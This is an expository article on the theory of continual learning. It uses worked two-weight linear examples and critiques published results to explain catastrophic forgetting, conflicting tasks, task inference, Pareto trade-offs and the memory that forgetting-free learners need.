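# Theoretical limits on continual learning without forgetting

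## What counts as forgetting, and as learning without it?

Continual learning is the area of machine learning concerned with training models on data that arrives in stages. A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes them until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Ordinary training mixes all the data and goes over it many times. A continual learner trains on one task, usually loses access to most or all of its data, and moves on to the next. It should master each new task without getting worse at the old ones, but neural networks trained in the usual way are bad at this.

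In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how bad forgetting can be and called the effect catastrophic interference, which most people now call catastrophic forgetting. Stephen Grossberg had already named the wider difficulty the stability-plasticity dilemma. A system with too much plasticity keeps losing what it has stored, while one with too much stability cannot take in anything new (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, 2013).

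In one of the 1989 experiments, a small network first learned the 17 sums that add one to a digit, then the 17 that add two. Within five learning trials on the twos, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none right (French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*). Researchers had known that new learning would disturb old learning, but had expected a milder effect. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Much of the theory depends on another observation in that chapter, that a network that forgets the first of two tasks can often learn both if the examples are interleaved, so lack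 of room in the network does not explain the loss.

### Tasks, tests and carried memory

A task is a distribution of inputs and their desired outputs, plus a test of whether a model performs well enough. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) describe learning on a sequence of tasks in a form general enough to cover almost any method. When task t arrives, the learner has its current parameters and a store of other information. It uses these and the new data to compute new parameters, and then a new store. Nothing else passes from one task to the next, so the parameters and the store are the learner's only memory of earlier tasks.

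Methods differ mostly in what they store. Elastic weight consolidation stores an estimate of how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the weights that mattered. Replay methods store old examples, or a second model that can generate imitations of them, and train on the examples or imitations alongside the new data. A third design stores a full set of weights for every task, so its memory grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

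Knoblauch and colleagues do not prescribe a particular test of performance on a task, because researchers disagree about what should count as forgetting. They require only that the test give a yes or no answer, for instance whether the model's average error on the task is at most some tolerance ε. A model retains an earlier task if it still passes that task's test after later training. Forgetting is the amount by which later training raises the model's error on an earlier task. If later training raises the error from 1% to 3%, the model has forgotten something but still retains the task under a 5% tolerance.

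Plasticity is the ability to reach good performance on a new task. Full plasticity is the ability to do so on every new task that the model could have learned from scratch.

### A model with two weights

A simple model might have two weights, w1 and w2, that both start at zero. Its output is w1 times the first input plus w2 times the second. Task A has one example, the input (1, 0) with target output 1, which requires w1 = 1 and leaves w2 free. Task B also has one example, the input (1, 1) with target output 2, which requires w1 + w2 = 2.

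Training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the error fastest. In a linear model with more weights than the task determines, gradient descent run to convergence reaches the weights closest to its starting point that fit the task. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) builds its general theory on this fact. Here, training on A moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). On B both weights contribute equally to the output, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and stops at (1.5, 0.5). The model now solves B, but on A it outputs 1.5 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25.

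None of this was necessary, because the setting (1, 1) solves both tasks. But (1, 1) is farther from (1, 0) than (1.5, 0.5) is, at a distance of 1 rather than about 0.71.

The solution set of a task contains every parameter setting that passes the task's test. If no error is tolerated, A's solution set is the line w1 = 1 in the plane of possible weights, and B's is the line w1 + w2 = 2. The common solution set of several tasks is the intersection of their solution sets, which here is the single point (1, 1). Adding a task can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Knoblauch and colleagues require an optimal learner's parameters to lie in the common solution set after every task, for every sequence of tasks it might encounter.

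To reach (1, 1), the learner needs the information that A depends only on w1, which the weights (1, 0) do not contain. A stricter task that required both w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 would also have left the model at (1, 0), and any change to w2 would then have hurt performance on that task. Replay supplies the missing information through A's one example. A learner that stores this example and trains on it together with B's ends at (1, 1).

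A third task, C, has input (1, 0) and wanted output 0, so it requires w1 = 0. Its solution set is a vertical line parallel to A's, so no setting solves both A and C. The setting (0, 2) solves both B and C. The table compares plain gradient descent, over one pass through the whole sequence, with a learner that always picks a setting that keeps as many earlier tasks solved as possible.

| After training on | Gradient descent: weights | Squared error on A, B, C | Careful learner: weights | Squared error on A, B, C |
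|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 0, 1, 1 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 2.25 | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 |
| C | (0, 0.5) | 1, 2.25, 0 | (0, 2) | 1, 0, 0 |

After C, both learners have an error of 1 on A. This error is unavoidable for any learner that solves C, because solving C means w1 = 0. Gradient descent also has an error of 2.25 on B, which a better learner avoids entirely. Measuring forgetting by error combines avoidable and unavoidable losses. A theorem about what learners can achieve has to separate them, usually by assuming that a common solution exists.

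Whether tasks conflict also depends on how strict the tests are. If every test allows a squared error of up to 0.25, the solution sets widen from lines to strips, and (0.5, 1.5) passes all three tests.

### Forgetting, regret and failure to learn

Regret, the usual measure in online learning theory, adds up a learner's losses as it learns. Evron and colleagues compute it from the model's loss on each task just before it trains on that task, whereas forgetting measures the final model's loss on earlier tasks. (Online learning normally subtracts the loss of the best fixed setting, which is zero when one setting solves every task.) In the two-weight example, the weights are (0, 0) before training on A and (1, 0) before training on B, and the loss on the upcoming task is 1 each time. Gradient descent and the careful learner therefore have the same regret over A and B, 2, and differ only in forgetting.

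Evron and colleagues give two extreme cases. In the first, the tasks' inputs point in unrelated directions. Learning one task doesn't affect performance on the others, so forgetting is zero, but it doesn't help with them either, so regret is large. In the second, a long sequence of tasks, each closely resembles the one before. The model's error on each new task is small, and average regret goes to zero. But the small changes add up, and by the end the model has lost almost everything it learned about most earlier tasks, so low regret is not evidence of retention.

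A learner that stays at (1, 0) keeps A forever but never learns B, so zero forgetting alone is not much of an achievement either. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that average accuracy can hide the difference between forgetting and failing to learn. A model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed, though the first model has forgotten a task and the second has failed to learn one. The chapter recommends measuring how well the model learns the current task separately from backward transfer, which is the effect of new training on performance on old tasks. Backward transfer can be positive, since practice on a related task sometimes improves performance on an earlier one.

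### When the model is told which task it faces

So far the model has seen only the input. A task label identifies, at test time, which task the input belongs to. Tasks A and C conflict because they require different outputs for the same input, but with a label the inputs are no longer the same. If we add a third weight, w3, that counts only when the label is C, then task C requires w1 + w3 = 0, and the setting (1, 1, −1) solves all three tasks.

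The label removes the conflict between the tasks, but training on C still causes forgetting. Gradient descent starts on C with weights (1.5, 0.5, 0), splits the correction between w1 and w3, and stops at (0.75, 0.5, −0.75), where the model again makes errors on A and B. To reliably avoid this, the model has to use the label to keep its parts separate. In the extreme case it has a complete network for each task and, as van de Ven and colleagues observe, forgets nothing. The remaining difficulty in that setting is doing better than one network per task by sharing what the tasks have in common.

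Their chapter distinguishes three scenarios, which a standard benchmark illustrates. It divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each.

- In task-incremental learning the model knows which pair it faces and chooses between, say, zero and one.
- In domain-incremental learning it does not know the pair, but the question is always the same, for instance whether the digit is even or odd.
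- In class-incremental learning it must choose among all ten digits, and so must in effect work out the task for itself. It never saw digits from different pairs side by side, and researchers often find this part particularly difficult.

An impossibility result for one scenario need not hold in another. A method that works well with labels may likewise fail without them.

### Lost, or only out of reach

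A rise in error shows that a model no longer gives the right answers, but not whether it has lost the information. French describes an early test of this, the "savings" measure, which is how long a network takes to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, though later work found cases where they did not.

The same thing happens in language models on a larger scale. In a controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. A recovery attempt at that point restored accuracy to nearly 100%, and an attempt at the end of the new training restored it to 96%. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case that needed no recovery procedure. They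 trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then on biographies of new people whose details overlapped only with the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly came back while the model trained only on the new people, and then slowly declined.

Palit and colleagues argue that the new training first shifts the internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction. The facts stay distinct from one another, but the model can no longer read them out. Once the model has learned the new facts, training largely reverses this shift, but small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and do lasting damage. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift, the collapse disappeared. For theory, this means that storing information is necessary but not sufficient for retention, since a model can fail the test while the information is still in its carried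 memory.

Some theorists measure forgetting in the parameters instead. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) measure how much the squared distance between the current parameters and an old task's optimum has grown since the model finished that task. They call this a surrogate and use it because it makes the mathematics manageable. It is reasonable when each task has exactly one optimum, but it can mislead when a task has many solutions. If (1, 0) counts as the optimum for A, the setting (1, 1) scores 1 even though it solves A perfectly, while gradient descent's (1.5, 0.5) scores only 0.5.

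### Forgetting as inconsistency

In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting by changes in a learner's predictions, without reference to tasks or errors on them. They argue that a learner can find nothing new in data generated from its own predictions, so if training on such data changes what it predicts on average, the training must have destroyed information the learner had.

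Forgetting can be measured using many copies of the learner. Each copy draws an outcome from its own predictions, trains on it by the usual rule, and repeats this for k steps. If the average of the copies' predictions matches the original learner's predictions, the learner is self-consistent over k steps. The size of any disagreement is its "propensity to forget".

A learner that starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees three heads in four flips, uses Bayes' rule to put the chance of heads at 2/3. An imagined head would raise that to 5/7, and an imagined tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the learner's own chances of heads and tails (2/3 and 1/3), is still 2/3. Sanati and colleagues prove that the average prediction stays the same in this way for any learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly, even when its model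 of the world is wrong. There is no such guarantee for learners that only approximate Bayes' rule, and the networks in their experiments, which were trained by gradient descent, did forget.

This definition covers several things that a rise in error doesn't show. A classifier can become much less confident in its answers without getting more of them wrong. Gains from backward transfer can offset losses within the same error figure. Error on earlier tasks is also undefined when there are no earlier tasks, yet Sanati and colleagues measured forgetting in networks training on a single unchanging task. Training was fastest at an intermediate amount of forgetting. In experiments where the task changed, forgetting jumped when it did.

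The consistency definition also does not count justified changes of belief as forgetting. If an exact Bayesian learner with vague prior beliefs learns task A and then task C, with equal noise on both, its estimate of w1 moves from about 1 to about 0.5, and its squared error on A rises from about 0 to about 0.25. This is forgetting under the error definition but not under the consistency definition, by which the learner has only weighed two contradictory pieces of evidence. The latter seems the better description.

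But the propensity to forget can also miss a decline on old tasks. If the two-weight model is at (1, 0), just before B arrives, and its predictions have no noise, training it on its own outputs produces no error and leaves its weights unchanged. Its propensity to forget is therefore zero, yet learning B raises its loss on A by 0.25. With noisy predictions, the measure would be above zero. Sanati and colleagues also consider a classifier that reverses all its answers at every step. Under their definition it does not forget, because it predicts its own reversals, but anyone relying on its old answers would find it wrong half the time. Guaranteeing that a model will keep its earlier abilities therefore still requires a test on the old tasks.

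## When can one model satisfy both old and new tasks?

A model passes all the tests so far only if its parameters lie in the common solution set. If that set is empty, no learner can pass them all, even with unlimited memory and computing power. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) therefore assumes that all tasks share at least one best parameter setting.

The general argument has three premises:

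1. A model passes a task's test exactly when its parameters are in that task's solution set.
2. Guaranteed retention means that after each new task, the parameters are still in the solution set of every earlier task.
3. Full plasticity means that after each new task, the parameters are in that task's solution set, unless the set is empty and the model could not have learned the task from scratch either.

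The parameters must therefore lie in all the solution sets at once. A learner can avoid forgetting and keep full plasticity only if every task it might meet shares a solution with all the tasks it has already learned. In the two-weight example, task A requires output 1 for the input (1, 0) and task C requires output 0. The model could have learned C from scratch, so full plasticity requires that it can still learn C after A, but no setting of the weights solves both tasks.

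The first premise is a definition and the other two only explain what the guarantees mean, so the open question is which tasks the learner might encounter. Knoblauch and colleagues define an optimal learner relative to a set of admissible tasks, which can be arbitrarily narrow. Some restriction is necessary because no optimal learner exists if the set includes both a task and its contradiction.

A model may be unable to solve three tasks together even if it can solve any two of them. Suppose task E has the input (0, 1) and target 0, so that it requires w2 = 0. The setting (1, 0) solves A and E, (2, 0) solves B and E, and (1, 1) solves A and B, but no setting solves all three. The model is too small, and adding a third weight that multiplies the product of the two inputs allows the setting (1, 0, 1) to solve all three tasks. No enlargement of this kind helps with A and C, because they require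 different outputs for the same input.

Peng and colleagues define an ideal learner that picks the settings with the lowest loss on the new task from among those that are best for all earlier tasks. If the tasks share a solution, this learner never forgets and learns every task. On A followed by C, it would retain A by keeping w1 at 1, which would leave an error of 1 on C, so it would learn nothing of the new task.

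### Which changes to a linear model are free

Suppose a model outputs a weighted sum of d fixed features of its input, and training changes only the weights. This happens, for example, when engineers freeze a large pretrained network and train only a final layer. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, Störk (2026) proves an exact formula for forgetting in this setting.

Write φ(x) for the features of input x, and suppose that after training on A the model gives the right output on every input of A. Later training changes the weights by D. The output on x then changes by D·φ(x), the sum of each weight change times its feature. Since the old output was right, this change is also the new error. Averaging its square over A's inputs gives

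rise in squared error on A = average of (D·φ(x))² = DᵀSD.

Here S is the average of the outer products φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, a d × d table of how strongly each pair of features occurs together in A's inputs. A's targets do not enter into it. (Störk works with half the squared error, so the published formula has a factor of ½.)

An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero. The change D therefore causes no forgetting on task A exactly when D·φ(x) = 0 for every input x in A, meaning that D is orthogonal to the features of all of A's inputs. A change in any other direction causes more forgetting when those features have larger components along that direction, and doubling the change quadruples the forgetting.

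In the two-weight model, the features are the inputs. A's only input is (1, 0), so S has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and DᵀSD is the square of the change in w1. Gradient descent on B moved the weights from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), so D is (0.5, 0.5) and DᵀSD is 0.25, the same error as before. The move from (1, 0) to (1, 1) changes only w2, so DᵀSD is 0.

The formula also shows that, if the model can fit each of two tasks exactly, the tasks conflict only when they require different outputs for some direction that can be built from either task's inputs alone. A and C conflict because both use (1, 0) but require different outputs for it. The inputs of A and B, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are not orthogonal, but neither is a multiple of the other, so the model can satisfy both tasks. Störk's conclusion that forgetting is removable if and only if the tasks use orthogonal feature directions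 is therefore too strong. The paper's own corollary makes orthogonality sufficient but not necessary.

Störk tested the formula on the ten handwritten digits, split into five pairs, using 300 fixed random features. Predicted and measured forgetting had a correlation of 0.999, as expected, because the formula is an algebraic identity. Each pair of digits effectively used only about two of the 300 directions. Most directions were therefore still free after any one task, and projection methods confine later training to these free directions.

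A new task may fit only partly into the free directions, those that leave the protected behaviour unchanged. Javidnia (2026), in *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, measures a task's compatibility as the share of its gradient's squared length that lies in these directions. At (1, 0), with A protected, only w2 is free. B's gradient has equal components on both weights, so its compatibility is ½, while C's gradient involves only w1, so its compatibility is 0. Javidnia proves that, for a single small step and given bounds on how sharply the loss curves, taking the whole free part of the step achieves at least one third of the compatibility times the improvement from an unprotected step. For B, that is at least a sixth of the unprotected improvement. The measure is local, however, and repeated steps along w2 would learn B completely even though its compatibility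 at (1, 0) is ½.

### The same condition for any model

A similar calculation works without assumptions about how the model is built. Let r be the model's error on some input of A, and let c be the amount by which later training changes its output on that input. The squared error rises from r² to (r + c)², a change of c² + 2rc. If the model had learned A perfectly, r is zero everywhere, so forgetting is the average of c², which is zero exactly when the outputs on A's inputs stay the same.

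The "only if" requires r to be zero. If the target is 1, a model that outputs 0.8 can change its output to 1.2 and keep the same squared error, or to 1 and reduce it. For classifiers trained on log loss, Störk derives a matching result, in which forgetting of a perfectly learned task equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new predicted probabilities are from the old ones.

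The condition applies to all possible inputs from A, including those the learner never stored. In one of Störk's experiments, a correction after every training step restored a network's outputs on 24 stored examples of A. Forgetting on those examples was zero to numerical precision, but the loss on other inputs from A was between 0.15 and 0.26. Javidnia likewise warns that a method that exactly preserves outputs on a finite set of examples may not preserve them on other inputs.

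For deep networks the output condition still holds, but the formula with S does not, because training on the new task also changes the features and makes an S measured beforehand out of date. In Störk's shallow networks, predictions from the old S had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with measured forgetting, up to moderate step sizes. In deeper networks this fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. When Störk replaced S with the curvature of A's loss, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new, the correlation was 1.00 at every tested depth. Computing that average requires data from A and the new weights, which are known only after training on the new task. The corrected formula can therefore explain forgetting afterwards, but can't be used to identify safe steps in advance.

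### The error that no learner can avoid

If two tasks require outputs that differ by g for the same input, and that input is equally common in both, the best single output is the midpoint. This leaves a squared error of g²/4 on each task, or g²/2 in total. If the input has frequency p in one task and q in the other, the best output is the average weighted by those frequencies, and the total error is g² × pq/(p + q). Summing this over all inputs gives a lower bound on the combined error of the two tasks. For A and C the bound is 0.5, which the model reaches by outputting 0.5.

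Many learners do worse than the lowest achievable total error. A learner that keeps task A but fails task C has a total error of 1, as does one that learns C but loses A. Störk compared such strategies on tasks that conflicted in some shared directions. Plain gradient descent raised the loss on the old task by 13.94. Training only in the free directions left the old task intact, but the loss on the new task could not fall below 13.94. In further runs with varying overlap, the best compromise had half the total loss of either strategy.

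Replay can't get below the floor, because the floor is a minimum over all possible functions. In Störk's simulations, full replay brought each task to its share of the floor and no lower. A real network may lack the capacity to reach the floor. On two conflicting sine-wave tasks with a floor of 0.50, a depth-three network trained on both together reached 0.60.

Störk estimated how much forgetting comes from this kind of conflict in language models trained on four text domains in turn. Their forgetting was between 0.16 and 0.40 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log loss), while the floor set by conflict was at most 0.005. Some predictor could therefore have avoided at least 97% of this forgetting, although perhaps not a network of that size. The estimate covers only one sequence of domains, and ordinary text may contain few outright contradictions. Still, it suggests that contradictory tasks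 can be a minor cause of forgetting in practice, even though they set the only limit that no method can avoid.

### When the model has to work out the task

A task label removes the conflict between A and C. Without one, the model has to infer the task from the input itself.

Rewriting Störk's floor shows how much this inference matters. If two tasks are equally common, the lowest possible squared error per example is the average of q(1 − q)g², where q is now the probability, given the input, that it came from the first task. For A and C the input contains no clue, so q is ½ and the floor is 0.25 per example. If a clue made the correct task 90% likely, the floor would fall to 0.09, and with a perfectly reliable clue it would be zero. Inputs where g is zero add nothing to the floor, because both tasks have the same correct answer there.

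Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, analyse class-incremental learning, where the model gets no task label. The probability the model assigns to the correct class is the probability it assigns to the correct task multiplied by the probability it assigns to the correct class within that task. If it assigns 0.5 to the correct task and 0.9 to the correct class within it, the product is 0.45. The log loss is the sum of the losses for these two predictions, so a class-incremental model performs well if and only if it makes both predictions well. Kim and colleagues also prove that predicting the task well is equivalent, up to constant factors, to detecting well, for each task, which inputs come from outside it.

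The result assumes that no input belongs to more than one task. Tasks like A and C violate this assumption, so the floor applies to them instead. Kim and colleagues point out that the theorem describes a finished model but doesn't show how to train one.

*Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (Khademi Nori and Kim, 2024) locates the difficulty in training. The paper breaks a classifier with many classes into one classifier for each pair of classes. Ten digits make 45 pairs. If the digits arrive two at a time, the model trains on five of these pairs and never on the other 40. When it later confuses digits from different tasks, it does so because it never learned to tell them apart, not because it forgot how.

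They also prove that a model which learns only to discriminate between the classes in its current task is not optimal overall, even if it forgets nothing. The proof assumes that the loss within tasks and the loss over all pairs have different minimisers, so it assumes most of its conclusion. More usefully, they show that a generative model, which learns what the inputs of each class look like, can compare classes it never saw together and can reach the optimum if it does not forget.

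Recent measurements confirm that inferring the task is a large part of the problem. *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested image classifiers that had learned a series of tasks. Each classifier was tested once choosing among all classes and once choosing only among the classes of the correct task. Knowing the task corrected around 80% of the errors on average over five datasets. Both tests used the same weights, so knowing the task did not undo any forgetting. Some of these errors would presumably also occur in a model trained on all the classes together, since classes from different tasks can look alike.

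Putting the scores of the different tasks on a common scale made almost no difference. A correction based on stored statistics of each task's features raised accuracy by an average of 4.39 percentage points across eight other methods. Many methods of this kind infer the task from the features of a pretrained network. *Dynamic LoRA-Experts and Prototype-Ensemble Matching for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) notes that the accuracy of these methods depends on how closely the pretraining data resemble the new tasks.

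### Choosing what to lose

Some conflicts remain because the input does not show which task it belongs to. In *PMF-CL*, Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026) treat this case as optimising several objectives at once. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting dominates it, so any change that improves one task makes another worse.

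Pareto dominance separates avoidable from unavoidable losses. After training on A, B and C, plain gradient descent ended at (0, 0.5), with squared errors of 1, 2.25 and 0 on those tasks. The setting (0, 2) has errors of 1, 0 and 0, so it dominates that result, and the error on B was avoidable. The setting (0.5, 1.5) has errors of 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which is better than (0, 2) on A but worse on C. Neither of these two settings dominates the other, and both are Pareto-optimal.

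To choose among such settings, Nair and colleagues give each task a weight and minimise the weighted sum of the losses. When the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), every Pareto-optimal setting minimises this sum for some choice of weights. By default, they weight each task by its number of examples, which gives the same result as training on all the data at once, whatever order the tasks came in. They also define forgetting differently, as the gap between the model's loss on a task and the lowest possible loss on that task, so a task the model never learned well counts as forgotten.

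For linear models with squared error, their algorithm finds this minimum exactly without storing old examples. It keeps the current weights and a running average of the tasks' S matrices, which takes on the order of d² numbers however many tasks arrive. With equally weighted tasks, the two-weight model would go from (1, 0) after A to (1, 1) after B, the common solution that gradient descent did not reach, and then to (0.5, 1.5) after C. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that this update is the same as recursive least squares, a statistical method from 1950. For other losses, the algorithm uses a quadratic upper bound on each task's loss and guarantees only an upper bound on forgetting, which may be far above the true value.

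A Pareto-optimal model can still do badly on a particular task. If nine tasks identical to C follow A, and all ten are weighted equally, the total loss is lowest at w1 = 0.1. The squared error on A is then 0.81, so the model has forgotten most of A, yet no other setting would do better on A without doing worse on C. A learner could instead set a fixed limit on A's error and minimise the other losses within it. If the limit on A's squared error is 0.25, w1 has to stay at 0.5 or above, and the error on C can never fall below 0.25, however much data from C the learner sees.

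## Must a learner that never forgets remember everything?

Even when all the tasks share a solution, a continual learner has to find it using only the newest task's data and the memory it has kept from earlier tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that a learner that always succeeds must have "perfect memory" of the past. Their definition requires a record of which parameter settings have passed every test so far, which is often much smaller than a record of all the data. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) instead takes perfect memory to mean that the learner should be able to save all the data it has seen.

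### The perfect-memory theorem

The theorem concerns optimal learners. For any sequence of admissible tasks, an optimal learner's parameters after each task must pass every test so far. The learner must also respond identically to any two tasks with the same solution set, even if their data differ.

Some different settings solve exactly the same admissible tasks. Suppose every input in every task for the two-weight model has a second component of zero, as in (1, 0) or (3, 0). The second weight then never affects the output, so the settings (1, 0) and (1, 5) solve the same tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues group such settings into equivalence sets, where the equivalence set of a setting is the intersection of all the solution sets that contain it. Here each equivalence set is a vertical line, and remembering one point on the line is as good as remembering all of it.

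A learner has perfect memory if it can rebuild, from its parameters and store, at least one member of every equivalence set that has passed every test so far, without including any setting that has failed one. Perfect memory does not require storing data. For example, whether the learner sees task A's example once or a thousand times, the same settings remain, those with w1 = 1, and it can record that line in a few numbers.

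The proof runs as follows:

1. When a new task arrives, an optimal learner finds a setting that passes the new test and has survived all the old ones.
2. A learner that can do this for any next task can also tell whether such a setting exists.
3. Its carried memory must therefore settle, for every admissible task, whether any survivor passes that task's test.
4. If some tasks can rule out everything except one equivalence set, the right answer after those tasks depends on whether that set had survived. The memory must therefore cover every surviving equivalence set.

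Theorem 2 of the paper makes three assumptions. The set rebuilt from memory contains only settings that have passed every test so far. It never regains a setting it has lost. For every equivalence set, some finite sequence of admissible tasks rules out every setting outside it.

Corollary 2 drops the first two assumptions and strengthens the third, so that each equivalence set must have a single admissible task that is enough to isolate it. Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate this with linear models, where only the best-fitting weights pass a task's test. They argue that unless the admissible tasks are heavily restricted, every setting of the weights will be the only solution of some task.

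### Can any learner meet the definition?

Suppose Corollary 2's condition holds and two equivalence sets have no member in common. Then one admissible task has the first set as its solutions, and another has the second, so no setting solves both tasks. An optimal learner must succeed on every sequence, including one that contains both tasks, so no learner is optimal and the corollary is only vacuously true.

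Theorem 2 has the same problem. Under its third assumption, one sequence of tasks isolates the first equivalence set and another isolates the second. Running one sequence after the other leaves no solution. If there is only one equivalence set, optimal learners exist but have nothing to remember.

Equivalence sets can also overlap, contrary to a lemma in the paper. Suppose a model has three settings, numbered 1 to 3, and there are three tasks with solution sets {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {3}. By the formal definition, the equivalence set of setting 1 is {1, 3} and that of setting 2 is {2, 3}, so both contain 3. Each equivalence set is also the solution set of a task, as Corollary 2 requires. Yet a learner that always chooses setting 3 passes every test without any memory.

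The lemma's proof wrongly treats a one-way relation as two-way. Setting 3 passes every test that setting 1 passes, but the reverse is false. The natural repair is to call two settings equivalent only if they pass exactly the same tests. Different equivalence sets then never overlap, and the two-task argument applies whenever there is more than one set.

Step 2 has a more serious problem. A learner that finds a solution whenever one exists need not detect when none exists. The proof assumes the learner returns nothing in that case, but under the paper's definition it always returns some parameters.

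The theorem becomes sound, and no longer empty, if the learner must either pass all the tests or report that no setting passes them all. Suppose two histories of tasks left different survivors but the same carried memory. Then some equivalence set survived one history but not the other. Under Corollary 2's condition, the next task could have exactly that set as its solutions. The learner would have to solve that task after one history and report failure after the other. It cannot do both with the same memory and the same new data, so its memory must determine the whole set of survivors.

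Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, describe the 2020 result as a lower bound that applies only to proper learners. By their account, the bound is only about as large as the memory needed to store a single hypothesis, so it does not grow with the number of tasks. Peng and colleagues discuss the 2020 paper's theorem on computational hardness, and avoid that hardness by assuming that a common solution exists.

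### When memory is needed

Usually we only need a learner to pass all the tests whenever some setting of its parameters can; it doesn't have to report every conflict. How much it must remember to do this depends on how many solutions each task has.

If every task has exactly one solution, the learner needs no memory. Any common solution must be the latest task's only solution, so the learner can solve that task and ignore the rest. Peng and colleagues point this out for linear regression and set the case aside as trivial, but Knoblauch and colleagues use it to illustrate Corollary 2. In this case, even a learner that reports conflicts would need to remember only whether a conflict had occurred and a single setting to compare with the next task's solution.

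Memory matters when several weight settings solve the newest task but only some of them also solve the old tasks. Consider a new task F for the two-weight model, with input (1, −1) and target 1, so that w1 − w2 = 1. The setting (1, 0) solves both A and F. Suppose a learner is at (1, 0) and has stored nothing else when task B arrives, requiring w1 + w2 = 2. The only setting that solves both B and the earlier task is (1, 1) if that task was A, and (1.5, 0.5) if it was F. The learner cannot tell which task it saw, so it must fail in at least one of the two cases.

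The same construction works for linear models with any number of weights. The survivors of a history form a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space. If two histories leave spaces that don't contain each other, some setting p survived only the first history and some setting q survived only the second. When the next task's solutions are the line through p and q, the answer must be p after the first history and q after the second, so the two histories must leave different carried memories. In the example, p is (1, 1), q is (1.5, 0.5), and the line through them is B's solution set.

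The learner does not have to keep this information in a separate store. It could move its weights to (1, 7) after A and to (8, 7) after F, since those points solve the respective tasks, and later recover the history from its weights. Any such memory requirement therefore applies to the weights and the store together. Later theorems count bits because weights of unlimited precision could hold any amount of information.

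### The Ideal Continual Learner

The ideal learner that Peng and colleagues define, for tasks that share a solution, keeps a full record of the survivors. Let K₀ be the set of all parameter settings. After task t, the learner keeps

Kₜ = the settings in Kₜ₋₁ with the lowest loss on task t.

Here a task's solutions are the settings that reach its lowest possible loss. The proof that this learner never forgets is by induction. Suppose Kₜ₋₁ contains exactly the common solutions of the first t − 1 tasks. By assumption, at least one of these solutions also solves task t, so the lowest loss on task t within Kₜ₋₁ is the lowest possible. The settings in Kₜ₋₁ that reach this loss are exactly those that also solve task t, so Kₜ contains exactly the common solutions of the first t tasks.

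The result is the same as that of joint training, which minimises a weighted sum of all the tasks' losses at once. The sum cannot fall below the weighted sum of the tasks' separate minimums, and only a common solution reaches that value. This holds for any positive weights, so retraining on all the data, if someone had kept it, could replace the learner's whole history.

When the tasks have no common solution, joint training and the ideal learner give different results. On A followed by C, joint training with equal weights sets w1 to 0.5, while the ideal learner keeps it at 1. *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (2026) observes that the more the later tasks differ, the less likely they are to have a common solution.

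Peng and colleagues also argue that Kₜ is the minimum a learner must remember. Suppose a setting w solves both of the first two tasks. If the learner can't tell from its memory after task 1 that w solved that task, it can't tell that w solves both, even after finding that w solves task 2. Any setting in Kₜ might be the one that later tasks require, so the learner has to keep all of Kₜ or equivalent information.

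This argument needs the same qualification as the perfect-memory theorem. If w is the only solution of task 2, the learner can choose w without knowing that it solves task 1, because the tasks are assumed to have a common solution. The argument works when later tasks have several solutions and only some of them solve the earlier tasks.

The assumption can fail on finite data, because two tasks may share a best setting on their full distributions but not on the samples the learner sees. Peng and colleagues therefore also analyse a relaxed learner, which lets the loss on each earlier task exceed its minimum by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. With high probability, this learner's expected loss on every task is close to the best possible. They call the original learner "ideal" because nobody can yet compute the full set of best settings for a deep network.

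### Constant storage in a linear model

A linear learner with d weights can easily keep a full record of the weight settings that solve every earlier task. These settings form a flat space, so the learner can store just one of them and a basis for the directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output on any earlier input. Every other solution is the stored one plus some combination of those directions.

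When a new task arrives, the learner searches only among these combinations. After task A, it stores the solution (1, 0) and the free direction (0, 1), so every candidate for task B has the form (1, 0) + a(0, 1). B requires the weights to sum to 2, so a = 1 and the learner moves to (1, 1). Moving further along (0, 1) would change the output for B's input, so that direction is no longer free and the learner deletes it.

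A task with many examples works the same way. The learner solves an ordinary least-squares problem for the coefficients of the free directions, then keeps only the directions that don't change its predictions on any of the new inputs.

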